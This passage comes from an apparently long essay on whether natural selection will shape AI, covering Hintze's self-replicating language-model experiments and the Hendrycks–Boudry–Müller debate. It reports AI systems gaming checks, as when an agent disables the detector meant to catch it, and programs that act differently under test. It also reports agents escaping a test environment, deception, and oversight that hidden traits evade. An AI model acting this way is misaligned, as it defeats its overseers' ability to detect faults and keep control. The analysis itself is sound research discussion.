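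An escaped agent could also rewrite its own software, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did, and copy the changes along with its weights, which would supply new variation. The agent could therefore evolve even if exact copying kept its weights from evolving.

### A text that trains the next model

Hintze asked whether language models could count as alive under a definition of life that requires Darwinian evolution. The paper compares five ways a model could reproduce.

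| What the offspring inherits | Where changes come from | What a copy costs |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, exactly | There are none | Copying a file |
| A text that trains a new model | Slips when a model writes out the text | Training a small model |
| The weights, slightly altered | Random changes to the weights | Copying a file |
| A text, and part of what the parent knows | Slips in the text | Days of computing |
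| The weights and a collection of training texts | Changes to the collection | One round of fine-tuning |

In the second mode, the inherited text is a program that trains a new model only to write out that same text. The text has the same two uses as von Neumann's description, because a computer follows it to build the offspring and the offspring learns to repeat it. A language model picks each symbol at random according to its probability, so it sometimes picks a wrong one, and these errors are the mutations.

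Software that Hintze calls "the box" runs the program, trains the model and then has it generate its text. The box handles every model the same way and never inspects the text. The models depend on it much as Tierra's programs depended on their simulated computer.

The first ancestor had a text of 1,791 bytes, or roughly that many characters. Hintze followed it for three generations and collected 20 offspring texts from the model in each. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, which makes 43 out of 60. If errors are independent, the chance of an exact copy is $(1-u)^{1791}$, so the error rate per byte is

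$$u = 1-\left(\frac{43}{60}\right)^{1/1791}\approx 0.00019$$

or about one error in 5,400 bytes. With only 60 offspring, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 3,400 to one in 8,800. The errors weren't independent either. In one offspring, the word "offspring" had become "ox.tering", with four wrong characters in a row, presumably because each character that a model writes affects its choice of the next. The figure is therefore closer to the rate at which a run of errors begins. At that rate, the error threshold for a version with a twofold advantage would be about 3,700 bytes, twice the length of this text.

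None of the inexact copies produced further copies. Schulte and colleagues' programs tolerated random changes much better, but those changes rearranged or removed working code. Most misspellings, by contrast, stop a program from running.

To test whether harmless changes would be inherited, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments to the program, which a model has to copy but the computer ignores. One offspring had "evs." in place of the word "ever" in a comment. All 20 of its offspring had the same misspelling, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those. The heredity condition therefore holds very well for changes that don't break the program.

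Hintze used Claude Opus 5.5 to write the ancestor's text, then tested whether other models could write their own text that worked for at least two generations. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven mid-sized open-weight models. The smaller of those two had 27 billion parameters. None of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally succeeded. Most models had only one conversation to try, so a failure is weak evidence that a model can't do it.

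### Selection for accurate copying

The first ancestor already copied itself too well to improve much, so Hintze deliberately built one that copied itself badly. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its text included 48 lines that set features such as the model's size and how fast it learned. Damage to one of these lines changed a feature slightly without stopping the program, so offspring varied in ways that selection could act on.

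Hintze started a population of 100 models from this ancestor and allowed each 40 trillion arithmetic operations. A model used some of these for its own training and one trillion for each offspring. If training took $C$ trillion, the model left $40-C$ offspring, rounded down. The box then drew 100 models at random from all the offspring to form the next generation.

Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose to 92%. For a text of about 2,750 bytes, the error rate therefore fell from roughly one in 950 bytes to one in 33,000. Two mutations account for the change, and every working model in the last generation had both. Each mutation had joined two lines, disabling both.

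| | Cost of training (trillion operations) | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| First mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| Both mutations | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation made training use more resources and reduced the number of offspring, but six times as many offspring were exact copies. This is another case of "survival of the flattest". The population nearly failed before these mutations spread. Only 7 to 12 of its 100 models worked in each of the first three generations after the ancestor's.

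The accurate copiers spread because their offspring worked, not because anyone chose them, so this is natural selection under rules that an experimenter set. But the result comes from only one population, and its ancestor was such a bad starting point that improvement was likely.

In an earlier attempt, Hintze chose parents in proportion to how little computation their training took, without considering whether their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained became the parent in 99 of 100 draws. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out one generation later. This was breeder selection on a poor measure of success. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoided this failure by rejecting agents that could no longer edit code.

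### Passengers in the text

The inherited text can include content unrelated to copying. Hintze tested what happens to such content in three long lineages. At each step, the fittest of several offspring replaced its parent, even if the parent was fitter.

In one lineage, the text included an abridged short story by Ambrose Bierce, which the models copied but never used. Selection favoured accurate copying that took little compute. The compute needed for each copy fell more than 20,000-fold, partly because the models lost their attention layer, the component that relates each symbol to earlier ones. A model that only has to recite one text can do without this layer by storing each symbol by its position. Meanwhile, the story lost its title, many of its words and 40% of its length. These losses reduced the compute needed for later copies, so selection may have contributed to them.

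Another lineage carried 100 questions with their answers, and its models could answer all of them at first. Answering correctly again had no effect on selection. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had changed and the models answered 84 questions correctly. Most of the changes were in the questions, one of which had become "Sporo played at Wimbledon?"

Only the third lineage learned something new. Its text included 64 letters that controlled a player in a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. The player couldn't tell the two apart at a glance, so it had to remember what it had seen. The ancestor handled 47.5% of the trials correctly, about what a random set of letters would achieve. After eight steps its descendants did better than any player without memory could, and at step 107 they handled every trial correctly.

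This was possible because the ancestor trained its offspring to predict the 64 letters with low confidence and the rest of the text with high confidence. An offspring therefore usually differed from its parent in about four letters and still copied itself reliably. Random mutations throughout the text would mostly have broken the program.

Using a language model didn't speed up the search. Hintze ran the same procedure with an ordinary program changing the letters at random, and the results improved about as fast. These models have learned only their own text, so their mistakes, unlike the changes a language model made to Core War programs, are as undirected as mutations in DNA. Hintze warns that someone with few resources could breed a tiny replicator to exploit a security weakness instead of catching blocks. The comparison suggests that an ordinary evolutionary search could find such an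 exploit just as well, although its result wouldn't copy itself.

Even the copying machinery deteriorated where the damage didn't affect selection. In the lineage that learned the game, an early mutation doubled the resources needed to make a copy, which didn't matter because selection depended only on the score. A later mutation damaged the part of the program that produced variation, and the program could no longer write three of the 12 possible letters.

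### How selection can end mutation

Retraining a model in every generation takes a lot of computation, so Hintze also tried letting offspring inherit the weights directly, with small random changes. In this mode, the model writes a program that copies and alters its weights. Each offspring then uses its altered weights to write its own version of the program, instead of inheriting its parent's.

The models had only 10,761 weights, and they again carried instructions for the block-catching game. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. The ancestor got half of the trials right. The second column of the table shows the results of the formula for exact copying with 10,761 weights.

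| Chance that a weight changes | Copies with no changed weight | Working models at the end | Trials handled correctly, on average | Best population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in a million | 34% | Most populations extinct | 57% | 65% |
| 30 in a million | 72% | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| 10 in a million | 90% | 61% | 60% | 77% |
| 3 in a million | 97% | 75% | 57% | 68% |

At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out, half of them before about generation 1,330. Biologists call this mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations accumulate faster than selection can remove them, until no working individual is left. The copying program took up most of what a model wrote, so most changes that had any effect damaged the program rather than the player. Lower rates slowed the decline but left less variation for selection to use, and no population came close to a perfect player.

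Another 12 populations at the highest rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, the models had begun to write the weight-altering instruction in a form that the computer ignored, so the program now copied the weights exactly. Freitas and Merkle wanted designers to prevent self-copying machines from evolving, and here selection had the same effect without a designer.

If mutation breaks one copy in ten, a version that doesn't mutate leaves 11% more working copies in each generation than an otherwise equal rival that does. After 50 generations, its numbers relative to the rival's have grown nearly 200-fold. The rival could still win by getting better at the game, because each additional trial that a model handled correctly raised its fitness by 20%. But it would have to find the improvement in time, since selection favors the version that leaves more copies now, whatever its rival's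 distant descendants might achieve.

Forbidding exact copies didn't help. Hintze ran 80 more populations in which an offspring identical to its parent had a fitness of zero, and all 80 died out.

Selection also favours accurate copying in living things, but their error rate levels off well above zero because greater accuracy takes more resources and selection is too weak to remove the last few errors. Computers can copy a file exactly without extra resources, so a language model's copying error rate can fall to zero. Hintze concludes that evolution in these replicators may limit itself.

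This conclusion depends on most changes being harmful, as random changes to a working program usually are. If changes improved the offspring on average, a lineage that stopped making them would fall behind. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence about models that could judge which changes to make. It also used one kind of mutation, which altered the player and the copying program indiscriminately. The lineage that learned the game perfectly had done so because it confined most of its changes to the player.

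### Teaching a child

None of these tiny models could hold a conversation. Hintze then tested whether a real language model could reproduce, using Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion parameters and is one of the smallest available. Its developers had trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, far more than it could write out for its offspring, so the offspring has to learn from what its parent writes.

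Hintze first fine-tuned the model to produce an inheritable text of 14,258 bytes. A computer that runs this text collects a large sample of the parent's writing and uses it to train a child from random weights. Through distillation, the child learns to match the probabilities that the parent gives to every possible next token. It also learns to write out the inheritable text. The parent and child don't share starting weights, so the hidden transmission of traits that Cloud and colleagues discovered should be weak here.

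To measure what the child had learned, Hintze compared both models with guessing on seven standard tests:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{child's score}-\text{chance}}{\text{parent's score}-\text{chance}}$$

For example, if guessing scores 25%, the parent 65% and the child 45%, the child has recovered half of its parent's margin over chance. After training on 2 billion tokens, the real child recovered an average of 36% of its parent's margin.

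The child recovered 78% of the margin on science questions that came with a helpful passage, but none of it on a harder set of science questions. It answered 28 of 100 factual questions, compared with 79 for its parent. The child kept half of the facts the parent was surest of and a quarter of the other facts the parent knew. Rare facts seldom appear in a sample of the parent's writing, so the child has little chance to learn them.

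The inheritable text was preserved much better. When Hintze asked the same child for 16 more offspring texts, 11 were exact copies and two others worked. So a child can inherit the means of reproduction almost intact while losing most of its parent's abilities. If every generation recovered 36% of the previous one's margin, grandchildren would have 13% of the original margin and great-grandchildren 5%. Hintze expects further losses in each generation, but tested only the first in detail.

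The evidence that this mode can sustain a lineage is therefore weak. Hintze judged an offspring text by whether it produced the right programs, not by whether a model trained with it could reproduce. One child's text did train a grandchild, but it specified only 100 million tokens of training, and the grandchild had no working offspring. The first child trained on so small a sample also had no working offspring, so more training might solve the problem.

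It is uncertain whether more training would make the children nearly as able as their parents. A curve that levels off at a recovery of 0.41, give or take 0.09, fits the test results, but a straight line fits them just as well. The curve and the line give very different predictions for larger samples, and Hintze trained no child on more than about 2 billion tokens.

Hintze considers a population of good copies unaffordable for now, but an AI company could easily afford one, even if a hobbyist could not. Training one child on 2 billion tokens took about three days on a consumer graphics card, or two days on a rented processor at a cost of $100 to $200. With 10 billion tokens each, 100 children would take four and a half years on the one card. A company could instead rent 100 processors at once, for roughly $500 to $1,000 per child, or $50,000 to $100,000 per generation. A better reason to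 expect that nobody will reproduce large models this way is that copying the weight file costs far less and loses nothing.

The model sizes are also mismatched, as in Anthropic's experiments. The smallest model that could write a working text in Hintze's work had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as the model small enough to teach a child model with the available resources.

### Copying first, then training

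Hintze didn't test the fifth mode, in which a model copies its weights exactly and then fine-tunes the copy. The copy would also inherit the fine-tuning texts, with some changes. If the changed texts led to a model that left more copies, both the texts and the improved weights would spread.

This mode would avoid the main weakness of each of the others. The offspring would start with everything its parent knew, unlike a child that learns from samples. Changes would affect the training texts and not the copying program, much as the successful block-catching lineage confined most changes to its 64 letters. Each generation would need fine-tuning, but not training from scratch.

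Other researchers have built some parts of such a system. Hintze cites models that write their own fine-tuning data and learn from it, and populations of models whose weights a program merges and mutates. In another system, a population of adapters evolves while the underlying model stays the same. Hintze knows of no system in which a collection of training texts is inherited, changed and selected. The model families on Hugging Face come fairly close, but people choose the parent model and the data.

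Hintze would call this mode "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution. But Zachar and colleagues' reply to Gabora also applies here, and these models would evolve by natural selection if they met Lewontin's conditions.

They could still stop changing, as the 12 frozen populations did, because an offspring that skipped fine-tuning would be cheaper and safer to make. Let $c$ be the share of a model's resources that fine-tuning uses up, $b$ the share of offspring that it ruins, and $g$ the average gain in the number of copies that the remaining offspring leave. Fine-tuning every offspring then beats exact copying only if

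$$(1-c)(1-b)(1+g)>1$$

If fine-tuning uses a tenth of the resources and ruins a tenth of the offspring, the remaining offspring must leave at least 23% more copies, on average, than offspring that weren't fine-tuned to make up for the loss. If it ruins half the offspring, as self-modification did in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, the rest must leave more than twice as many.

Random changes to a working model would rarely meet that condition. A capable model that chose its own training texts might, particularly if it fine-tuned only a few offspring and copied the rest exactly. Failures would then affect only those few, and the model could test each one before copying it further. Software developers similarly keep the old version until they know the new one works.

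## The argument that natural selection will shape AI

The idea that machines would evolve is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. The English novelist Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. He predicted that machines would one day rule the world and that people would be to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". Boudry and Friederich quote this prediction in *The Selfish Machine?* and object that many early predictions of machine evolution treated evolution as a climb towards perfection, with machines as the next step. Natural selection has no such direction, and in Tierra it produced shorter programs and parasites.

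Later writers relied less on the idea of progress. In 1991, the physicist Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin predicted that within about a century people would create artificial organisms that could reproduce and evolve beyond their original designs. The psychologist Susan Blackmore proposed that digital information is a "third replicator", after genes and memes, because machines can copy, vary and select it without people. Copying by machine doesn't seem enough to create a new kind of replicator, since photocopiers duplicated chain letters decades ago. Selection by machine would be a bigger change, although in the Darwin Gödel Machine people wrote the rule that automatically chose parents.

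### Hendrycks's two premises

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety turned the idea into an explicit argument. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from two premises:

1. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens people's safety measures.

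He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

To support the second premise, Hendrycks first argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. Agents will vary because companies, armies and individuals want them for different purposes. They will resemble earlier agents because developers customise existing ones, and because agents may imitate, design or train others. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse architectures, data and training environments that worked before. Some agents will spread more than others because they are more accurate, cheaper or easier to adapt.

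He then describes how competition might select among AI agents. Suppose that most companies tell their agents never to break the law, while a few tell them not to get caught breaking it. An agent with the looser instruction has more options, so it will generally make more money. Companies also remove human checks that slow their agents down, particularly after months without a mistake. They give the agents vaguer goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. A company that refuses to do any of this loses business to one that does, so it isn't enough for some developers to build unselfish AI.

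Other traits could spread without anyone wanting them. If two agents are equally useful, the one more deeply embedded in a company's daily work is more likely to survive, because switching it off would be disruptive. An agent that only seems useful can also do well, because people reward wrong answers that they believe are right.

Hendrycks points to the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The deep-learning systems that replaced such programs perform better and have more uses, but their developers understand them less well. This history is good evidence that people will accept less transparency in return for better performance. It is much weaker evidence for selfishness, since a system can be hard to understand without working against anyone.

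The first premise comes from biology. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. Animals do help relatives and others likely to return the favour. Hendrycks expects neither kinship nor reciprocity to protect people from AI systems that surpass them in every kind of thinking and no longer depend on them.

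### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. According to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, an AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, describes selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI that helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret.

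These definitions are so broad that they might cover a pocket calculator that put clerks out of work. They make Hendrycks's conclusion easier to reach but less alarming. Boudry and Friederich use a narrower definition, under which an AI system that understands its own situation is selfish if its survival, and perhaps its reproduction, is among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want.

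The agent that breaks the law without getting caught may be selfish by Hendrycks's definition, because it harms other people and its profits lead companies to copy it more. But it does what its owner wants, and it might let the owner switch it off at any time. Competition between companies could therefore favour agents that harm outsiders without producing any that care about their own survival.

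An agent that is hard to switch off comes closer to the narrower meaning, since its owner might prefer one that is easier to replace. But an agent can be hard to switch off without having a drive to survive. Customers already keep old software because replacing it would be expensive, and the seller may have planned it that way.

### Why dogs are tame

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. In their view, Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". He shows that it applies to AI by using Lewontin's minimal definition, which also covers plant breeding. He then predicts selfishness from what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses the parents. Hendrycks says in an appendix that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance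 in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it has little theoretical importance, but reply that it matters enormously for predicting which traits will evolve.

Dogs are their main example. People have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and owners often kill a dog that attacks people or stop it from breeding. The resulting dogs are close to the opposite of selfish, although the population meets all three of Lewontin's conditions.

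A population is domesticated, in this sense, if people control its reproduction. House cats are at best partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich judged that AI systems were domesticated because people decided which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

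They don't claim that domesticated means safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Both populations would be fully domesticated, but dangerous because their breeders wanted them to be.

Boudry and Friederich think people's liking for floppy ears is enough to explain why cocker spaniels have them. One can always say that the spaniels' genes manipulate people into copying them by producing floppy ears, but in their view this adds nothing. Talk of selfish replicators is more useful when nobody is choosing what to copy, as with a habit that people pick up from one another without thinking.

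### More and less Darwinian

Boudry and Friederich also argue that evolution can be Darwinian to a greater or lesser degree. They use Godfrey-Smith's 2009 framework, which compares populations on several scales, including how accurate copying is, whether small changes usually have small effects on fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic would score highly on most of these scales. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because they don't mutate.

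They expect AI to be a marginal case too. Developers borrow ideas from competitors, which tangles the lines of descent, and sometimes replace a whole design at once. They also understand enough about their systems to predict some of the effects of a change. All of this weakens the link between one generation's success and the next generation's traits. Animal breeders have a simple formula for that link:

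$$R = h^2 S$$

Here $S$ is how far the chosen parents exceed the population's average for some trait, $h^2$ is the share of this difference that their offspring inherit, and $R$ is the resulting change in the average. Suppose developers choose agents that happen to score 10 points above average on a measure of stubbornness. If new versions keep 90% of the difference, average stubbornness rises by 9 points. If redesign leaves only 20%, it rises by 2. Hendrycks is right that any resemblance satisfies the heredity condition, but selection changes the average less when the resemblance is weak.

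That is a reason to expect less from natural selection, but it doesn't show that AI will be tame. The MATLAB contestants borrowed from several programs at once and made occasional leaps, and selection still contributed a great deal to their progress. Redesign can introduce unwanted traits as well as remove them. The comparison with dogs is the stronger part of Boudry and Friederich's reply, because it concerns what people select for.

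### Traits that breeders can't see

An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness to avoid being discarded. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is circular as an explanation of how selfishness evolves, because only a system that is already selfish would have a reason to hide it. For the process to be Darwinian, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without provoking a response from its designers. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

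The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who says that selection must create the first selfish system. But in Darwin's theory, variation comes first, and selection acts on the variants that arise. Concealment can also arise without a motive. Some of Cicala and colleagues' 32-byte programs evolved to behave differently during tests, and one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by disabling the detector meant to catch it.

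A little arithmetic shows when breeders would lose control of a trait. Suppose that an unwanted trait gives an AI system a fraction $g$ more copies than its rivals, and that in each generation breeders detect and discard a share $d$ of the systems that have it. The trait spreads if

$$(1+g)(1-d)>1$$

If the trait has a 10% advantage, breeders can stop it from spreading by catching just over 9% of its carriers in each generation, but only if they catch every form of it at that rate. Suppose it has an obvious form that breeders catch half the time and a hidden form that they catch 5% of the time. The obvious form multiplies by 0.55 per generation relative to its rivals and quickly disappears. The hidden form multiplies by 1.045, so after 50 generations it is nine times as common relative to those rivals. Breeders would catch a shrinking share of the trait's carriers as the hidden form spread.

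These numbers are invented, and real breeders would try to improve their detection. Harris's model also includes selection for deception. The example still shows that Boudry and Friederich's condition isn't especially hard to meet. Selection for tameness can produce tame systems, systems that only appear tame, or a mixture, depending on how well people can tell them apart.

### Breeding for intelligence

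In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry gave Hendrycks's side of the argument new support with *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Szathmáry co-wrote a standard work on the major transitions in evolution. *Evolvable AI* considers AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve.

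They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. They argue that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems such as Tierra. A system could be dangerous without human-level intelligence, as viruses are.

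This is nearly the same distinction that Boudry and Friederich draw between domesticated and feral systems, but Müller and colleagues don't find domestication reassuring. Boudry quotes their main objection in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Farmers select animals and plants for traits such as fur colour, milk taste or stalk size, which don't affect how well farmers can control them. Developers, however, select AI for cognitive capacity, and people can control the things they breed because people are more intelligent.

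Boudry answers that ability doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Programmers have improved chess computers for decades, and these now far surpass the best human players without becoming any harder to control.

He is right that selection for ability doesn't by itself supply a motive. But chess is a poor test of the objection, because skill at chess doesn't help a system get around a restriction, while skill at programming can. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could disable a detector because they could edit code, which was also the skill they were selected for. Greater ability can reduce $d$, the share of unwanted systems that breeders catch. If $d$ fell from 20% to 5%, a trait with a 10% advantage would go from shrinking by 12% per generation to growing by 4.5%. Breeding for intelligence may therefore give an existing fault a better chance of spreading, even if it doesn't create the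 fault.

In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered Boudry's letter to the journal. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that breeders will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. For example, if a system fails disastrously in one task out of a million, a test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of revealing the fault. If the system then carried out ten million tasks, it would fail about ten times.

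Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this carries some risk but points out that breeders have always worked this way. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. But potato breeders often ended up with poisonous varieties after a dormant gene became active again, according to his earlier paper with Friederich. A farmer can stop planting a poisonous potato, and developers can withdraw an AI model if nobody else has a copy of it.

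### Does a deceptive model gain anything?

Müller and colleagues also cite deception by existing AI systems, which they think could give those systems leverage over people. Boudry doubts that this is deception in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't intend to deceive either, but its genes spread because the false eyes fool other animals. Boudry argues that once a language model is in use, its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. It learned from text by people, who sometimes lie, so it writes deceptive text where a person might.

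That may explain where the behaviour comes from, but deception can still affect how many copies of a model are made. If developers keep whichever version scores best on a test, and one version gets the best score through deception, the deception has caused more copies to be made. The agent that disabled its detector benefited in this way. A model already in use may also win customers by telling them what they want to hear. Boudry replies that AI companies retrain models that deceive people, so the trait lowers fitness overall, but this applies only to deception the companies discover.

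He also cites the writer Will Rinehart, who says that competition has improved AI models' behaviour because companies want good results on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people intend. Rising scores are encouraging and would be hard to explain if the market simply rewarded bad behaviour. But they reflect only the faults that the tests can detect, so they can't rule out the spread of hidden ones.

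AI systems can cause serious harm without being shaped by natural selection. A reader's comment on *What Does AI Want?* mentions the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The agents had no long history of natural selection in the wild. The incident counts against Boudry's picture of systems that passively wait for instructions, but it would be evidence of evolution only if agents that behaved this way left more descendants than others.

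### Are buyers breeders?

Müller and colleagues think selection among AI systems looks more like ecology than farming, and they object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. When anyone can download a model, it is easy to copy and change, and users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. A company may select for obedience, but a social media platform might then select for whatever keeps people watching or gets past filters, and a criminal might select for the ability to carry out attacks.

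Boudry responds that domestication has usually involved many breeders. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without a common plan, often unconsciously. If breeders want different things, their choices should push AI in different directions, making a takeover by a single selfish type less likely. People who select AI for crime or addiction are still breeders, as tobacco companies were when they designed cigarettes to be addictive. The resulting harm comes from human intentions rather than blind evolution.

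Markets can make technology safer. Boudry and Friederich's best example is aviation, where passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it, and airlines investigate every accident. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had expected competition to erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a reactor and that engineers understand it less well, so regulators will find it harder to anticipate what might go wrong.

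Another difference is that airline passengers risk their own lives when they choose an unsafe plane, while the buyer of an AI agent may not suffer when the agent misleads customers, pollutes a river or breaks into a competitor's computers. The buyer is still a breeder, because they can examine the agent and reject it. But the people the agent harms have no say in whether it gets copied, unless a law gives them one.

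Competition can also select among the breeders. Suppose that one company in ten uses agents that break the law, that all the companies start at the same size, and that the lawbreakers' business grows by 20% a year relative to the rest. After 12 years the lawbreakers would have about half the market, even though most of the breeders wanted honest agents and none had changed its mind. This seems to be the strongest version of Hendrycks's argument. It doesn't depend on calling breeding "natural selection", because nobody sets the criterion by which companies grow or fail.

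The formula for unwanted traits also applies to companies, so the lawbreakers in this example lose their advantage if the authorities close more than one in six of them each year. Aviation became safer under rules of this kind. Armies are harder to control this way because no regulator has authority over them. If human approval slows down a weapon, an army that requires it may lose to one that doesn't, and its preferences then stop influencing which weapons people build.

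Market competition therefore counts as breeding for traits that buyers can see and care about. Hidden traits can spread without anyone breeding for them if they happen to increase sales. Traits that hurt outsiders can spread because buyers want them, or because companies that tolerate them drive out companies that don't. These last two processes are domestication in Boudry and Friederich's sense, since people still control reproduction, but outsiders can still be harmed.

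### If people lost control of reproduction

Animals that regain control of their own reproduction are called feral. Both sides agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they went feral, meaning that they copied themselves and competed for computing power without human supervision. Boudry thinks this will probably happen at some point, by accident or because somebody wants it to.

As a reader points out under *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, feral dogs descend from tame ones and remain less hostile to people than wolves are. An escaped AI might likewise keep much of its training at first. How long the effects of that training lasted would depend on whether obedience affected how many copies the AI left. An AI that shut down whenever somebody asked would presumably leave fewer.

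Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to remove such systems would select for those best at avoiding removal, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with tame AI systems helping to hunt down feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill off all their prey.

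A parasite that destroyed its only host would die with it, so the comparison with parasites holds only while feral AI depends on people to supply electricity and maintain computers. Boudry himself mentions an important exception, that humans helped drive many large animals to extinction, but he thinks feral AI would face more capable opponents than those animals did.

The two sides disagree most about how close this is. *Evolvable AI* asked whether the world was approaching a "Wuhan moment", a reference to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudry objected that the virus's ancestors had evolved in the wild for a very long time, whereas people have controlled AI throughout its history. He made the same point for a wider audience in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread the comparison, which was meant to show that people knew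 the routes by which new diseases reach humans and could have regulated them more strictly. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledged that this ability didn't evolve, but said that it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

Boudry and Friederich add that highly intelligent AI systems might not undergo blind selection even if they escaped, because they could plan their own development and would have little reason to leave it to trial and error. This may be right for a single system without rivals, but planning wouldn't exempt competing systems from selection. A system that planned to expand would soon outnumber one that deliberately stayed small and harmless, however carefully both had planned.

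### Controlling who may copy

Müller and colleagues propose restricting replication, treating variants of AI models as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, central human control over the reproduction of AI must be "absolute and complete".

Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides agree on at least one rule. Complete control over reproduction would require much more than this ban. A government could restrict future releases, but it would need very intrusive surveillance to find every copy that people have already downloaded.

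The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that policy should address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion, since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse. Boudry replies that restrictions also do harm, and blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. He accepts that a risk of irreversible catastrophe may deserve special treatment, but questions whether technical experts on AI know enough about how living things come to have goals.

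Regulators would also need a way to tell when a system has moved from the breeder scenario towards the ecosystem scenario. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking whether a system has five properties:

- It can start new copies of itself without help.
- Its changes persist, for example in memories, tools, code or adapters.
- Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning or self-modification.
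- Some versions do better than others, whether on tests, in the market or at avoiding removal.
- It has access to the outside world through browsers, rented computers, robots or similar means.

This is largely Lewontin's list with independence and access added. Rana and Singh would forbid agents to obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. They would also require developers of powerful agents to record the descent of every prompt, memory, adapter and merged model. These records would let researchers measure selection, but missing and incorrect labels on Hugging Face suggest that voluntary records won't be good enough.

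### Humans and AI as one evolving unit

All these arguments treat people and AI as separate populations. The biologist Paul Rainey thinks they could instead become parts of a single evolving unit. Evolution has occasionally joined independent organisms, as when two microbes merged to form the complex cells that make up animals and plants. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such major transitions in nearly four billion years.

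For selection to act on pairs of humans and AI devices, the pairs must differ in fitness and pass those differences on. Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that this would be easy to arrange. Children already inherit their parents' genes. If parents also copied the algorithms from their AI devices to their children's devices, the children would inherit the partnership as well. A social custom of copying would be enough, without a new biological mechanism.

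If one such partnership led families to have 10% more surviving children than others, it would become about 2.6 times as common relative to the others after ten generations, or roughly 250 years. An AI system that people recommend to their friends could spread much further in a week. Its success would have little to do with how many children its users have, and selection on the AI alone would overwhelm selection on the pairs. Rainey's scenario therefore requires AI to pass mainly from parents to children, whereas companies now distribute the same model to millions of unrelated people.

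Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that as people and AI grow more dependent on each other, selection could eventually act on the two together. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes the idea as still speculative. Selection on human-AI pairs would favour whatever made more pairs, whether or not the people in them were better off. Selection on whole animals has similarly produced bodies in which most cells leave no lasting descendants.

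## Mathematical models of AI systems designing their successors

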